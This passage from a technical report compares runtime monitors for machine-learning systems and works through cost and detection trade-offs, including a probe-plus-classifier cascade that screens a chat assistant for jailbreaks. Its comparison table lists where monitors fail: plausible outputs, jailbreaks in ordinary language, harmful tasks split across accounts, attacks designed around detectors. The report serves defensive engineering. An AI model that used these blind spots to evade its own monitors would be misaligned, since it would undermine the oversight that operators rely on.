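| Twice the pedestrians | 5 | 0.32 | 54% | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
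| Twice the vehicles | 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |
| Twice both | 2 | 0.74 | 74% | 0.192 |
| Twice both | 5 | 0.55 | 60% | 0.220 |

In every kind of traffic, the fifth version crashed less often than the earlier version when each ran alone, but more often when each ran with the monitor. With twice as many vehicles, it caused 26 per cent fewer crashes alone and 18 per cent more with the monitor. Further training had mostly removed crashes that the monitor could have prevented, and the remaining ones were harder for it to prevent.

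If the monitor worked as well with version 5 as it did in tests with version 2, the system would average 0.107 crashes per kilometre. The actual average was 0.174. Terrosi and colleagues therefore recommend retesting the complete system after every change to the model, although this takes far more testing than assessing the model and monitor separately.

The simulated cars crashed every few kilometres, so the numbers do not apply to real vehicles. The simulation also never let a false alarm brake the car, although such braking could cause a rear-end crash. The researchers present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is.

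### When doing nothing is cheaper

Good detection does not guarantee that acting on alarms will help. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robots whose models turn camera images and instructions into movements. It checked 15 combinations of monitor and test setting against five common measures of detection and timing, and the monitors passed 61 of the 75 checks. None of the combinations showed a lower cost than never intervening, and only five did better than random alarms raised at the same rate.

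The response to an alarm explains part of this. Replacing an immediate stop and reset with a scripted recovery cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13. But when the robot was already good at its task, there was still no clear evidence that any monitor was better than none. With thresholds chosen to minimise cost, five of eight configurations raised no alarms on the test data.

### The monitors side by side

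The table summarises the monitors from the earlier sections. The times come from different hardware and tasks, so they only indicate rough size.

| Monitor | Access needed | Extra computing | Delay | Catches | Misses | Against adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: rules on outputs | Outputs, earlier frames | Very little, more with tracking | Up to 0.16 s with tracking | Impossible sizes, jumps, flicker | Plausible, steady errors | Weak, since an attacker can aim for a plausible output |
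| Consistency: second sensor | Independent measurement | Little | Little | Large position errors | Errors within the sensors' tolerance | Strong if the attacker cannot alter the second sensor |
| Consistency: second model | Inputs and outputs | One model run | Small if parallel | Errors the models do not share | Shared errors | Uncertain, since one attack may fool both |
| Consistency: repeated answers | Text | Five to ten answers and their comparison | At least the comparison | Arbitrary errors | Repeated errors | Not designed for attacks |
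| Robustness: certificate from precomputed bounds | Weights | Little per input | 2 to 16 ms | Answers a small change could alter | Stable errors | Proven, but only within the certified distance |
| Robustness: altered copies | Inputs and outputs | One run per copy | Small if parallel | Fragile attacks and answers | Attacks that survive the changes | Weak against jailbreaks in ordinary language |
| Attack: query history | Past queries | A search | Short with a hash table | Long runs of similar queries | Attacks prepared elsewhere | Weak if the attacker varies the queries |
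| Attack: single-image detector | Image, sometimes activations | From very little to several runs | 0.3 to 30 ms | Known attacks | Attacks designed around it | Mostly poor |
| Attack: probe | Activations | Almost none | Almost none | Known harmful requests | Many new jailbreaks | Weak alone |
| Attack: exchange classifier | Text of the exchange | One run of a smaller model | Depends on its size | Harmful requests and replies | Tasks split across accounts | Better tested, though experts have broken some versions |

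### A choice for the runway camera

Suppose the camera takes ten frames per second and the detector needs 40 milliseconds per frame, which leaves 60 milliseconds for monitors. The operator will accept losing at most 5 per cent of the correct frames. These limits are assumptions. So are the rates in the table, except in the last row, which uses the rates that Dario and colleagues measured.

| Monitor | Time per frame | Errors caught | Correct frames flagged |
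|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on size and movement | 1 ms | 30% | 1% |
| Comparison with satellite position | 1 ms | 50% | 2% |
| Second detector | 40 ms | 50% | 10% |
| Check on network features | 1 ms | 20% | 8% |

Randomized smoothing needs far too many detector runs to fit this limit. The table shows some combinations of the other monitors, assuming independence:

| Combination | Time | Errors caught | Correct frames lost |
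|---|---|---|---|
| Rules or satellite | 2 ms | 65% | 3% |
| Rules, satellite or features | 3 ms | 72% | 11% |
| Rules, satellite or second detector | 42 ms | 83% | 13% |
| Rules, satellite, or both of the others together | 43 ms | 69% | 4% |

The second detector would fit in the time available, but it would raise too many false alarms. Requiring the feature check to confirm its verdict solves this, but adds 41 milliseconds and catches fewer than four more errors in every hundred. The first combination is the better choice. When the model's error rate is 20 per cent, this combination has a safety gain of 0.13, a residual hazard of 0.07 and an availability cost of 0.02.

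The rules and the satellite comparison would probably both catch the largest errors. If their verdicts on errors have a correlation of 0.5, the pair catches 54 per cent of errors instead of 65. If the aircraft loses the satellite signal, only the rules remain, and they catch 30 per cent. The engineers should therefore treat a lost signal as an alarm.

### A choice for the chat assistant

Suppose that the assistant receives a million requests a day, 100 of them attacks, and that answering a request takes 100 units of computing. Suppose also that the operator can use 5 units per request for monitors and refuse at most 0.1 per cent of harmless requests.

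| Monitor | Units per request it reads | Attacks caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, high threshold | 0.1 | 60% | 0.1% |
| Probe, low threshold | 0.1 | 95% | 2% |
| Probe, very low threshold | 0.1 | 99% | 15% |
| Exchange classifier | 25 | 90% | 0.05% |

The classifier alone would cost five times the budget. The probe alone meets both limits only at the high threshold, where it misses 40 attacks a day. A cascade in which the classifier confirms the probe's alarms does better. With the low threshold, the probe passes on about 2 per cent of requests, so the cost is

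0.1 + 0.02 × 25 = 0.6 units

and the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90, or 86 per cent, of attacks if the two are independent. Whatever the correlation, it catches between 85 and 90 per cent.

The very low threshold raises the computing required to 3.85 units and the detection rate to 89 per cent. Catching about four more attacks a day would take as much computing as answering 32,500 requests. By the threshold rule, this makes sense only if a missed attack does great harm.

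The cascade would refuse at most 500 harmless requests a day, the number the classifier alone would refuse. If the two monitors' false alarms were independent, it would refuse only about ten, and about 90 per cent of its alarms would be real, compared with 15 per cent in the worst case. The operator can measure the actual number by running both monitors on ordinary traffic without acting on their results. Measuring how many new attacks get past the probe is harder, because people have to try to evade it.

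With the low threshold, 4.4 units per request are left over for detecting wrong answers. Generating ten more answers takes 1,000 units, so the operator could do this for about 4,400 requests a day. If 5 per cent of the assistant's answers are wrong, there are 50,000 errors a day, and the check would catch at most 9 per cent of them, even if every answer it examined was wrong and it detected them all. A probe for semantic entropy could run on every request instead, and the assistant could look up documents before answering the most uncertain ones.
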